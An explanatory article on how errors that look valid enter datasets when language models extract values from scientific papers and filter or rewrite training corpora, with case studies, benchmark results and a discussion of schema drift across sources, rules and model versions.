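# Silent errors when AI systems curate the datasets that future models train on

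## How AI systems build datasets and what makes an error silent

A dataset is a collection of examples that people use to draw conclusions or train a model. Data curation means making a dataset by collecting sources, extracting values or text from them, labelling, filtering and rewriting the results, and selecting what to include. For decades people did this by hand or with programs that followed fixed rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing part of it, both in the sciences and in building new language models.

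Like human curators, these models make mistakes. Engineers repair the mistakes that stop the work or leave visible damage. But some mistakes produce an entry that looks like any other, so it ends up in whatever people build from the dataset, including the next model.

### From papers to a database

A literature-derived scientific database is a table of measurements gathered from published papers. Each row is a record, such as one mineral in one experiment, and each slot in the row is a field, such as the mineral's name or its stiffness. The schema lists each field's meaning, unit and permitted values, for example "temperature, in kelvin, a number above zero".

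Shakya, Samuels and colleagues (2026), in *LitCurate*, describe a pipeline of this kind and give counts for every stage. They wanted the parameters that describe how minerals in the Earth's lower mantle compress under pressure. A language model turned that goal into 20 search queries. The software ran each query on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, once for each of twelve three-year periods, and kept up to 50 results each time. The searches produced at most 12,000 results, which included 1,846 distinct, usable papers. A model read their abstracts and kept 1,030, and the team obtained PDFs for 918 of those.

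A PDF fixes where marks go on a page but often holds no reliable information about which number belongs to which table column, so a conversion program has to rebuild the text and tables. Conversion succeeded for 917 papers. A quick pattern search removed 67 that showed no sign of the wanted quantities, and a second screening by a model, this time on the full text, kept 312. For extraction, a model received each paper's text with the schema and had to return its answer in the schema's format. This yielded 1,334 records from 205 papers. The volumes in these records had 33 different unit labels, which the team mapped onto four standard units, a step called harmonisation. The released records keep their provenance, the stored link from each value back to its source.

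Many pipelines add another check before release. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system for biomedical papers in which one model designs the searches and the schema, another extracts records, and a judge model accepts or rejects them. The generator is whatever writes a record, label or text, which in Starling is the extracting model. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects the result. In Starling it is the judge model, but it can also be a person or a rule such as "reject any temperature below zero kelvin".

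### From the web to a training corpus

The text a language model trains on is called its corpus. A corpus is made up of documents, much as a database is made up of records, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that also develops language models, describes the whole sequence in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), its report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

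The engineers collected web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with computer code and tens of millions of PDFs. Conversion stripped menus and page markup from the web pages and recovered text, formulas and tables from the PDFs. Filtering began with fixed rules that removed malicious sites, repetition and near-duplicates. One language model then deleted advertisements and boilerplate line by line, and another scored each document on qualities such as factual accuracy and information density. Only documents with high scores stayed in the dataset. Models then rewrote web passages in other styles or turned them into questions with answers. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data.

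Labelling can spread one model's judgments across a whole collection. For computer code, a large model scored each sample ten times, and the engineers took the lowest score. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce these labels across the collection with less compute. The last step is setting the mixture, the share of each kind of text at each phase of training. JD.com raised synthetic data above 60% of tokens in the middle phase. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token corpus in 19 categories, in which filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38% of the rest.

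### How much of the work models do, and why people cannot read it all

Synthetic data is now a standard component of language-model training, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how developers first gathered as much web text as they could, then used models to filter it as the supply levelled off, and more recently had models rephrase it. Models rephrased two trillion tokens for a single corpus, Nemotron-CC. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than eight trillion model-written tokens produced for a mixture of 20 trillion, of which training used 17 trillion. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* that general coding agents can run the loop of choosing fine-tuning data.

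The Starling system can turn a one-sentence task description into a finished dataset without human help. Jones and colleagues ran it over 22.5 million scientific papers and obtained about 6.3 million records, at roughly a tenth of a cent each, for six tasks. When two strong commercial models examined samples of the accepted records, they rejected between 0.6% and 7.7%, depending on the task and the model. These rates cover only records that Starling kept, so they don't measure how many it missed. Human-curated datasets also contain errors. In one widely used, hand-curated database of whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, reviewers confirmed wrong labels for 16.5% of the molecules they could compare, against 1.7% for Starling. Both figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers read only the cases in which the two sources disagreed.

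People cannot read everything that goes into these datasets. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) puts the manual screening of 10,000 records at about 83 person-hours, or half a minute each, while a model screened them all in four minutes. Checking extracted values takes longer. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), Bölücü, Irons and colleagues timed scientists who corrected a model's tables in four real projects. The scientists averaged 3 to 13 minutes per paper, depending on the project, and changed between 3% and 35% of the values. At three minutes each, Starling's 22.5 million papers would take more than 1.1 million hours, or about 560 working years. Reading a 20-trillion-token corpus once, at 250 words a minute, would take about a billion hours. People therefore look at samples and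 leave the rest to automatic checks, so an error outside the samples is found only if one of those checks flags it.

### Loud and silent errors

A loud error leaves a visible sign, such as a crash, a file in the wrong format, or an empty required field. In the run that Shakya and colleagues report, one PDF failed to convert and 12 papers failed at extraction. The log lists all 13 failures, so anyone can go back to them.

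*From unstructured to structured* (Chen, Xu and Cheng, 2026) describes constrained decoding, in which software lets a model write only what fits the required format. This prevents malformed output but doesn't make the content more accurate, since a well-formed record can still contain a wrong number. With formatting errors gone, a larger share of the remaining errors is silent.

A silent error is a wrong, misplaced or wrongly omitted item that looks valid and raises no alarm in the pipeline. The simplest kind is a wrong value. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) built a database of Pockels coefficients, which state how strongly an electric field changes the way a crystal bends light. In their first pipeline, a unit conversion changed the unit label but not the number, so each affected entry had a legitimate unit but the wrong number for it. Dropping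 a qualifier also makes a value wrong, and Chen, Xu and Cheng warn that a model tends to store "approximately 400 °C" as 400 °C.

A system can also record a correct value under the wrong label or condition. Manoj and colleagues examined the false positives from an earlier run (outputs with no match in the reference data) and found that nearly half were errors of this kind. Chen, Xu and Cheng call the mismatch between a value and its experimental conditions "the most insidious error". A search of the source paper will find the number, so the entry looks better supported than it is.

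Inspecting a dataset's records doesn't reveal what was wrongly left out. Shakya and colleagues searched the finished database of 1,334 records for 50 open-access papers known to contain the values they wanted, and 13 were missing. The catalogue search had not returned nine, one had dropped out because the catalogue held no abstract for it, and the screening models had excluded three.

Training corpora have counterparts to all of these. A rewritten passage may contain a date that the original did not, an accurate document may be labeled as junk, and a filter may discard good text and leave no trace of it in the remaining data.

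### Counting errors

To count silent errors, someone has to know the right answers. A gold standard is a set of records that experts have read and agreed on, which others can use to score a pipeline. To build one, Shakya and colleagues had a mineral physicist read 50 papers and list 220 records, and had a second expert audit the list.

Precision is the share of the items a pipeline produces that are correct, and recall is the share of the items sought that it finds. The model used for the final database, Claude Fable 5, matched about 196 of the 220 records and produced about 22 that matched none of them, so its precision was about 90% and its recall 89%. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, matched only about 118 records but produced just three extras. Its precision was about 97%, but its recall was 54%, which a check of precision alone would miss. Scoring standards also differ in strictness.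 Manoj and colleagues scored individual values together with their labels and conditions against 303 hand-read values from 16 papers, and their pipeline reached a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.48.

Whether errors are correlated matters as much as how many there are. Random errors are independent, so if a scan of one paper turns a 7 into a 1, the correct figure in three other papers outnumbers the mistake. Systematic errors repeat in the same way across records. For example, an extractor may misread a unit convention in every paper that uses it, and the wrong values then appear correct because they agree with one another.

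Suppose a record has 20 fields and each field is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The invented example below has 1,000 such records, and 1,000 of their 20,000 fields are wrong, so field accuracy is 95% in every row.

| How the 1,000 wrong fields fall | Records free of error | Records with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 5% chance in each field | about 358 | about 642 |
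| All in one field, wrong in every record | 0 | 1,000 |
| All in 50 records, wrong throughout | 950 | 50 |

Real pipelines lie between these patterns because errors share causes. A bad scan damages every value from one paper, while a misunderstood convention damages one field across many papers. Manoj and colleagues found that errors cluster by paper, publication era and extraction route, such as text, table or scanned image. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), a study of materials data, shows how accuracy varied by route: 94.93% for values copied directly from text and tables, 92.04% for values derived by equation, and 83.49% for values read off figures. In the mineral data of Shakya and colleagues, the models extracted the numbers well, but all of them did worst on the name of the equation behind the numbers, which papers often leave unstated.

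A high average score on individual fields can hide how many records contain an error. Bölücü and colleagues tested extraction on 18 scientific datasets and scored complete records, because scientists need findings made up of several dependent fields. They used F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Their best average was 28.4 out of 100, across the ten datasets large enough for that test. This scoring penalizes a record heavily for one trivial error, but it is closer to the needs of a user who wants a material, its property and the measurement conditions together.

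### The route of one wrong value

An early version of Manoj and colleagues' extractor stored "5 kV/cm", an electric field strength in one paper, as a temperature of 5 K. The pipeline promoted that record and six others as "canonical" before an audit of the code caught the error. Two of the seven records were defective.

Without the audit, other checks could have missed this error. The entry is a positive number in the right unit, and 5 K is an ordinary temperature for a low-temperature experiment, so it passes both a format check and a range check. A crude search for the value in the source text also succeeds, because the text contains a 5 followed by a k. A person who reviews the record as part of a sample will confirm the coefficient but may well stop there, unless the instructions say to check the temperature too.

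A team then trains a model to predict coefficients from the material and the conditions. The model treats a measurement made at some other temperature as evidence about behaviour near absolute zero, where the true coefficient may be ten or a hundred times its room-temperature value. One such record among thousands may do little harm, but if the extractor misread field strengths throughout, the model learns a false pattern. The team may then use the model to check values from the next batch of papers, and reject a correct low-temperature measurement because it differs from the prediction. The original error has then caused a correct value to be left out. The team may also use the model's predictions to fill in missing values, so that later models train partly on earlier models' output. Researchers study model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over repeated rounds of training, in this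 setting.

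## How values go wrong when models read papers

Extracting a value from a paper takes four steps: converting the page into text, finding the value, linking it to its material, condition and unit, and writing it into the record. Each step produces its own errors, and most of them leave a record that looks complete. For example, one extractor stored an electric field of "5 kV/cm" as a temperature of 5 K. It read the digit correctly but linked it to the wrong quantity and unit. Some errors come from the papers themselves, which contain typos and miscopied numbers that even a perfect extractor would store.

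### Converting the page

Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of a page into text, confuses 1 with 7, 3 with 8 and 5 with 6, and loses decimal points and minus signs. Conversion software can also read straight across two columns or separate table cells from their headings. In an early pipeline from Manoj and colleagues, who built the database of Pockels coefficients, a step meant to repair spacing turned the formula BaTiO₃ (barium titanate) into "Ba Ti O", and every later stage worked on the damaged text.

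A damaged label is harder for a person to spot than a garbled formula like "Ba Ti O". A crystal has several Pockels coefficients because its response depends on direction, and the digits in each label identify the directions. In one table, conversion turned "rS131" into "rS31", which looks like a valid label in the field's shorter notation. Even if the number beside the label is correct, it is now assigned to a different direction.

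Extraction errors are worst in old papers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) could obtain two of their hardest papers only as images, and OCR corrupted the exponents. A wrong exponent changes a value by a factor of ten or more, but the leading digits still match the source. Li, Sadekar and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with graphs. In *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework*, they extracted data from papers on virus survival and removal by water treatment, and found low-resolution scans with cut-off axes or illegible scales.

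Models still make extraction errors when they can also see the page image. When Manoj and colleagues added a pass that used the image, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43 but precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38, so they dropped the pass.

### Finding the value

Only some of the numbers in a paper are its own measurements. One record in the Pockels database listed cadmium telluride's coefficient as 110 pm/V. The "110" came from ⟨110⟩, the notation for the crystal direction along which the experimenters had split their samples. The paper's actual coefficient is 15.5 pm/V, about a seventh of the stored value. In another case, a rule-based extractor found the phrase "modes 4–6", which refers to numbered vibrations of a crystal, and stored it as a Pockels coefficient because the word "Pockels" appeared in the same sentence.

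Cited values are a more common problem. Authors often quote a well-known constant to compare with their own result, such as the coefficient of gallium arsenide in a paper on another material. An extractor that mistakes the quoted value for a new measurement counts the old one twice, and often records the copy under the citing paper's material and conditions. If these copies stay in the dataset, one laboratory's measurement can look like matching results from several laboratories. The checks in the Pockels pipeline flagged 86 of 816 candidate values as cited or comparison values.

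Models seem to invent values less often, at least for the main measurement. Manoj and colleagues found no confirmed case, although their pipeline held back three values that did not appear word for word in the passage meant to support them. Collecting too much is more common. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's precision was between 0.24 and 0.33 on three sets of virus data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was between 0.17 and 0.28. Recall was higher than precision every time, so the models found a larger share of the wanted rows than their precision suggests, but mixed them with unwanted ones.

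### Binding the value to its material, condition and unit

A number means little unless the record includes what it measures, in which material and under what conditions. Older extractors attach a number to the nearest label. One of them recorded 1133, the subscript of a coefficient, as the uncertainty of the value before it.

Language models take meaning into account, so they avoid many of these mistakes but make subtler ones. They stored a Pockels coefficient as a piezoelectric coefficient, which describes how far an electric field deforms a crystal. They also filed values for a mixed crystal containing lead titanate under pure lead titanate. In one batch, every record had the same default material. Li and colleagues saw models swap experimental conditions between two viruses, such as SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, when a paper discussed them close together.

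In an earlier run of the Pockels pipeline, precision was 0.74 when Manoj and colleagues scored only the numbers, and much lower when they also required the right label and conditions. Reading digits more accurately would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. The difficulty is that a paper may describe several devices and put the best efficiency in a table, the recipe in the methods section and the durability test in a supplementary figure. To fill one record, the extractor has to find the details of one device in all three places and ignore those of the other devices.

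### Writing the record

When a schema requires a number, the pipeline has to convert words into a number. Manoj and colleagues asked their extractor to keep measurement conditions in each paper's own wording, but a later step still had to convert that wording into fields, and that step produced the last four errors below. Strain is the amount by which a material stretches or shrinks.

| Wording in the paper | What the pipeline stored | What changed |
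|---|---|---|
| "5 kV/cm" | 5 K | A field strength became a temperature |
| "below 50 K" | 50 K | An upper limit became an exact value |
| "partially relaxed" | a strain of exactly 0% | A rough description became an exact value |
| "0.88% biaxial compressive" | a positive strain | Compression became stretching |
| "partially poled" | an entry in the strain column | An electrical state became a mechanical one |

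Format checks do not catch these errors and may contribute to some of them. The pipeline in *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether each extracted recipe has permitted procedure names and numeric results. If a recipe fails, the software sends the model the errors and prompts it again, for a total of up to three attempts. Any field that still fails becomes null (empty). But any well-formed answer passes the test, even if it is wrong, so a retry can turn a detected error into an undetected one.

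A null can also mislead, because unless the pipeline stores a reason for each one, nobody can tell whether the paper omitted the value or the model failed to write it properly. Only 6,230 of the 15,642 raw records in that project contained a light intensity, since many papers leave it out. A record can also contain contradictory values. One in the Pockels database had a stiffness of 783 GPa in its text field and the correct 7.83 GPa in its numeric field, and merging units across papers introduces more errors of this kind.

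### The VerifiedLab benchmark

Individual cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether a better model would help. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 18 generators on 100 papers about perovskite solar cells. These cells are stacks of layers, each with its own recipe, and one thin layer with a particular crystal structure absorbs the light.

The schema has 97 fields describing the best-performing device in each paper, including its layers, material synthesis, fabrication, electrical performance and stability over time. Experts read the papers independently and resolved their disagreements before any model scored the results. Each of the 16 proprietary and two open-weight generators then wrote one record per paper, which gave 9,700 field decisions per generator. Yao and colleagues ran every generator twice, with and without written instructions on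 how to choose the device, rank conflicting evidence and decide when to leave a field empty. After calibrating OpenAI's o3 model against expert decisions, they used it to compare the generators' answers with the experts' records.

A field counts as correct if the expert and the generator agree on its value or both leave it empty. A generator errs if it omits a value that the paper gives, writes a wrong value, or fills a field for which the paper gives nothing. Because papers leave so much out, an entirely empty record scores 36.4%, or about 3,530 of the 9,700 decisions. A generator that correctly extracted only half of the values the papers give, and left the other fields empty, would score about 68%.

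With the instructions, the strongest proprietary models recovered most of each record. The two open-weight models scored close to what an empty record would score, mainly because they left fields blank. For most of the proprietary models, wrong values were more common than either omissions or values with no basis in the paper. Accuracy penalises a blank and a wrong value equally, but a user can see the blank. A stronger model can therefore score much higher even though a larger share of its errors is hidden from the user.

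Yao and colleagues sorted the fields by what they require of a reader:

- **Isolated values (24 fields)** appear once, in one place. Generators did best on these, and almost always got the speed and duration of spin-coating right (a way of spreading a liquid into a thin film).
- **Conditions (43 fields)** belong to one processing step or one test, and accuracy was lower.
- **Relational fields (30 fields)** hold an ordered list or a value with several parts, such as the sequence of layers or the concentration of each ingredient. Generators did worst here, and they usually wrote something wrong instead of leaving the field empty.

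In stability fields, the usual mistake was to supply a test condition that was not in the paper. Models may therefore rarely invent the main measurements but often invent the details around them, where a typical value is easy to guess.

The order of difficulty was nearly the same for every generator. Strong and weak models alike did worst on the concentrations of additives and ingredients, the atmosphere during each processing stage, and the stability protocol. Using one model to check another is therefore least reliable on the fields that most need checking. It can still expose an error when both models get a field wrong, because they may write different values.

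Written instructions helped every generator overall. They improved fields that depend on a convention, such as a yes-or-no entry for whether the layer was deposited in two stages. Some fields that require connecting distant passages, such as the list of starting compounds, got worse.

The benchmark is a controlled experiment with expert answers. Yao and colleagues also ran one of the generators, GPT-5 mini, on 10,258 papers to build a real database. Recall was higher than precision overall and in all but one category, so wrong values again outnumbered missing ones. This evidence is weaker because two models judged the results, and one of them was GPT-5 mini itself. Yao and colleagues left the stability data out of their own analyses because they considered it too unreliable.

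### What changes when the same model reads the same paper again

Romanov and colleagues measured how much the values that models extract from papers vary between runs. They asked seven models to rebuild a table from a 2006 review of how tightly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control heart muscle contraction. Through the models' ordinary web pages, they supplied 18 of the original papers and a detailed prompt written by an expert. The papers covered 39 of the table's 40 sets of conditions, each with seven fields, and every model extracted all 273 values five times.

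| Model | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 94.1–96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 89.0–93.8% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 89.4–92.7% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 80.2–93.4% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8% | 79.9–91.9% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6% | 75.5–93.0% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 78.4–95.2% | 89.0% |

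Kimi K2.6 reached 95.2% in one of its five runs and no more than 80.2% in the other four. A team that had run it only once might have seen the 95.2% and thought it nearly as good as GPT-5.5.

Across the seven models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% changed between right and wrong. Repeating the runs reveals the values that change, because the answers disagree, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that a model makes the same way every time.

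The last column shows how much a majority vote helps. If a model were right 82.5% of the time on every value and its errors were independent from run to run, at least three of five runs would agree on the right answer about 96% of the time. Kimi K2.6 had that mean accuracy, but its majority vote was right only 89.0% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from voting. The errors concentrate on particular values, and further runs on those values mostly repeat the same errors.

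The models again had more trouble with contextual values. They gave the two binding constants correctly in about 99% of cases, but identified the troponin preparation (the form of the protein or tissue used in the experiment) in only 80.7%. Some papers were much harder than others, but which ones depended on the model. On one paper from 1987, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. On another from the same year, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. These differences are encouraging for checks that compare models' answers, and they temper the more pessimistic reading of VerifiedLab.

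A second experiment supports this. Romanov and colleagues asked the seven models whether ten papers on brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue, met 23 reporting criteria. Where two human reviewers agreed, a model matched them 93.2% of the time when its five runs all gave the same answer, 65.0% when the runs split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two. Five runs of one model reached 89.2% agreement with the reviewers, while a vote among five different models reached 93.3%. These were yes-or-no questions, however, and a model extracting a number can be wrong in many more ways.

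When the models wrote their own prompts instead of using the expert's instructions, GPT-5.5's score fell from 95.6% to 90.3% on a subset of eight papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 32.5 percentage points. When research agents had to find the papers themselves before extracting values, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered only 39.9% of the values.

### Papers with dozens of results

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies into an overall estimate. It requires several details about each result: which two variables it connects, which is the predictor and which the outcome, what statistical method produced it, and how large the effect was. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on extracting these details from 52 papers in five fields, including medicine, civil engineering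 and social science.

Tan and D'Souza first asked the models for single facts, then asked them to link those facts. With one paper at a time, the average F1 for facts about the study itself, such as its country or sample size, was 0.62 for Qwen3-VL and 0.50 for GPT-5.2. These scores dropped to 0.30 and 0.20 when the models had to link the facts. For variables and methods, both models' scores fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Performance was even worse when the models were given all the papers in a field at once.

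Two kinds of binding error were common. In the tasks that paired variables, 15.5% of the false entries were exact swaps of predictor and outcome. A swap leaves a simple correlation unchanged but changes the meaning of a regression coefficient. In the tasks that also asked for the method, 21.6% of the false entries contained a real pair of variables with the wrong method, effect size or condition. This happened most in papers that analyse the same variables several times, where every part of the false entry appears somewhere in the paper.

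Tan and D'Souza report an F1 of 0.00 for both models on the complete record (both variables, method, conditions and effect size). They also report an average recall on the same task of 0.45 for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since recall that high would normally produce an F1 well above zero. The steep decline from single facts to linked ones is better supported than the exact zero. A single expert made all the reference annotations, so mistakes in them would count against the models.

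Small omissions often made the models' summaries wrong. The models correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants in only 20% of cases, although their F1 for the sample sizes themselves was 0.66. They got the mean sample size wrong in more than 60% of cases, because leaving out a single study changes the mean.

### How often people make the same mistakes

These scores compare models with an ideal record, but the practical alternative is a person, who also makes mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted extraction with human-only extraction in six ongoing systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure. In the AI-assisted group, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a human reviewer checked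 it. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an answer judged the differences.

The reviews yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies. Of these, 9.0% were wrong with the AI-assisted method and 11.0% with the human-only method. The rates of major errors were 2.5% and 2.7%, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the study shows no clear difference in major errors. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

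Missed items were the most frequent error in both groups, whereas wrong values were the most frequent in VerifiedLab. The human check may explain part of this difference, because a reviewer can compare a filled field with the paper and correct it, but has to search the whole paper to notice that something is missing. The AI-assisted method got 99.2% of the values it supplied right, but people working alone reached 98.9%, so the kind of data must also have played a part.

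People struggle with binding too. For *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) had 13 specialists correct records that an early version of their pipeline had filled in. The specialists reached full consensus in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed about which performance figures belonged to the same device, even though they had shared guidelines and started from the same draft. Romanov and colleagues found mistakes in the published table they used as their answer key, including a wrong conversion factor and magnesium concentrations listed under the wrong entries. They noticed because nearly all the models' answers differed from the table in the same places.

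### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Models | Task | Human correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude 2.1, 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet | Data from 63 studies for systematic reviews | Yes | 9.0% wrong, 2.5% with major errors |
| Romanov and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four others | Seven fields for 39 known sets of conditions | No | 82.5–95.7% accuracy |
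| Shabih and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and others | Solar cells in 20 papers | No | Precision above 0.9 for the three named models |
| Yao and colleagues | 18, including GPT-5 mini | 97 fields on the best device in each of 100 papers | No | Wrong values were the largest class of error for most proprietary models |
| Tan and D'Souza | GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL | Linked results in 52 papers | No | F1 of 0.20–0.30 for linked facts |
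| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Virus data from text, tables and graphs | No | Precision of 0.17–0.33 |

Much of the spread in scores comes from what each team counted. Romanov and colleagues checked whether the expected values were present and did not penalize extra rows. GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected rows but also produced 2.7 extra rows for each one. Most of the extra rows were real data that did not answer the question. If a database accepted every row, about 27% of its rows would be wanted, close to the precision Li and colleagues measured with older models. Tan and D'Souza also counted unwanted entries as errors, which lowers their scores.

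A precision above 0.9 in one perovskite project is compatible with persistent failures in the other because the two projects set different tasks. Shabih and colleagues paired every extracted cell with the most similar cell in the reference before comparing the fields, and they had tuned their pipeline to favour precision over recall. Yao and colleagues required each generator to pick out the best device first, so a wrong choice could make dozens of fields wrong. Their schema also contains many more of the conditions and ordered lists that models find hardest.

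Human correction probably explains why the oldest models in the table have one of the best results. Gartlehner and colleagues measured a model and a reviewer together, so their 2.5% is weak evidence of what Claude 2.1 would have put into a database unsupervised. Their finding also can't justify a pipeline that extracts millions of records and checks only a few.

Newer models can do better on the same task. DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the troponin papers. But in tests by Shabih and colleagues, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1. In VerifiedLab, stronger models did better on every category of field, but the fields that were hardest for the weakest models were also hardest for the strongest.

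## How fields change meaning as a dataset grows

A record can match its source paper exactly and still mislead, because other values in the same column mean something else. Schema drift is a change, over time or between sources, in what a field means or how a pipeline fills it, while the field's name stays the same. It causes systematic errors, because it can affect every record from one source, batch or software version. Drift happens when papers follow different conventions, when harmonisation relabels a number without converting it, when a team revises its rules midway, or when the model behind the pipeline changes.

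### Papers that follow different conventions

The coefficient for how much an electric field skews a crystal has two common notations. The full notation lists two equal components, d131 and d113. The shorter Voigt notation adds them together as d15, which is therefore twice d131. Manoj and colleagues, who built the Pockels database, point out that a value moved between the notations without this conversion is wrong by a factor of two. The error is hard to notice because papers using either notation can be correct, their numbers have the same unit, and coefficients vary so much between materials that a factor of two rarely looks odd.

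Some conventions are harder to see. A crystal has one Pockels coefficient when it is free to deform and another when it is held rigid, and the two can differ by a factor of two or more. Authors mark the difference with a superscript, which often goes missing. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (Datta, 2026) describes how the same pipeline groups reports of one quantity to check whether they agree. The software can group measurements of rigid and free crystals separately, but this option is off by default because many papers don't state which they measured.

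Other sciences have the same problem. Medical papers report the spread of their data as either a standard deviation or a standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. In a study of 100 people, the two differ tenfold. The critical temperature of a superconductor may be the temperature at which its resistance starts to fall, reaches the midpoint of the fall, or reaches zero.

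A source can also change its own format. When it renames or re-encodes a field, the old parser usually returns an empty value and someone discovers the gap downstream, according to *O-Funnel* (2026), which presents software for extracting data from documents whose structure changes.

### Conversions that change the label but not the number

Harmonisation, which is meant to remove these differences, can also introduce new ones. One paper in the Pockels corpus gives coefficients for potassium niobate in units of 10⁻¹¹ coulombs per newton. The database uses picometres per volt, a unit ten times smaller, so the pipeline should have multiplied each number by ten. For four coefficients, it changed the unit but not the number, which made the values ten times too small. Five stiffness constants from the same paper were 100 times too small in the numeric field.

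Merging labels can also cause errors. In some crystals, symmetry makes the coefficients r23 and r13 equal, so the pipeline records both as r13. Datta found that merging equivalent labels raised recall on the Pockels coefficients in the gold standard from 0.593 to 0.658, with almost no loss of precision. But when a paper lists both coefficients, the merged column contains the same measurement twice, and Manoj and colleagues found 12 records affected. In potassium niobate, which has lower symmetry, the two coefficients are different quantities, and the same merge would put both under one label.

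Harmonisation can also delete information. Manoj and colleagues found 51 records that had lost their strain labels at this stage, though their values were intact. Such records show how a coefficient changes as a crystal stretches, but without the labels they look like conflicting measurements of the same crystal.

### Rules that change partway through

Teams revise their instructions as they learn what goes wrong. If they keep their older records, the finished dataset contains records made under different rules. Datta's modelling database has 448 records from several runs, and the earlier runs used older acceptance rules and a shorter list of materials. The pipeline had filed the mixed crystal under pure lead titanate, and the crystal got its own name only when Datta added it to the list. In a database that keeps records from before and after such a change, the "material" field means different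 things in the older and newer records.

This makes it hard to tell why a model trained on the data gets better. Datta trained a model on four successive versions of the database and tested it on materials left out of training. The model beat a simple average for one of four left-out materials when the database had 10 materials, and for nine of 13 when it had 22. Wider coverage, better acceptance rules or different papers may explain the gain. Datta calls the versions "not directly comparable" and recommends a controlled test that varies only the number of materials.

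A revision can also damage fields it was not meant to change. Manoj and colleagues revised a prompt so that the extractor would tag each value's origin more accurately, and recall fell sharply. They detected the drop using a gold standard and rejected the revision. A team without a gold standard might have noticed only that the tags had improved.

### A new model behind the same prompt

Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same prompt and the same 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. They compared the models' answers with those of human reviewers, who had filled in 21 fields per paper. Average accuracy rose from 77.95% with GPT-4.1 to 81.67% with GPT-5, but the change varied widely between fields.

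| Field | GPT-4.1 against reviewers | GPT-5 against reviewers | GPT-4.1 against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of the article | 72.6% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Number of disciplines involved | 77.9% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| Built on an open-source platform | 76.1% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Code available for download | 79.1% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| Methods used to evaluate the simulation | 53.9% | 71.4% | 62.3% |

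Each paper can have several answers in the last row, so its scores measure how much two lists of answers overlap. The small declines in the first two rows could be due to chance, because each model read each paper only once, at a setting that lets its answers vary.

The disagreement between the models matters more for drift than the change in accuracy. Accuracy on the main purpose changed by only 2.6 percentage points, but the models chose different answers for 24% of the papers, or about 129. Two runs of the same model would also disagree on some papers, and Cinar and colleagues didn't measure how many. Still, if a team switched models halfway through this column, part of any difference between its two halves could come from the switch.

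*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) describes a similar pattern over time. Google's Gemini classified seven of 12 mathematics tasks correctly, and seven again after a seven-week gap that included a model update, but its answers on individual tasks had changed. A second tool, Coteach, fell from nine correct to six. Coteach's model version is not public, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an update was responsible. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how common such changes are, but Gemini's results show that overall accuracy can hide them.

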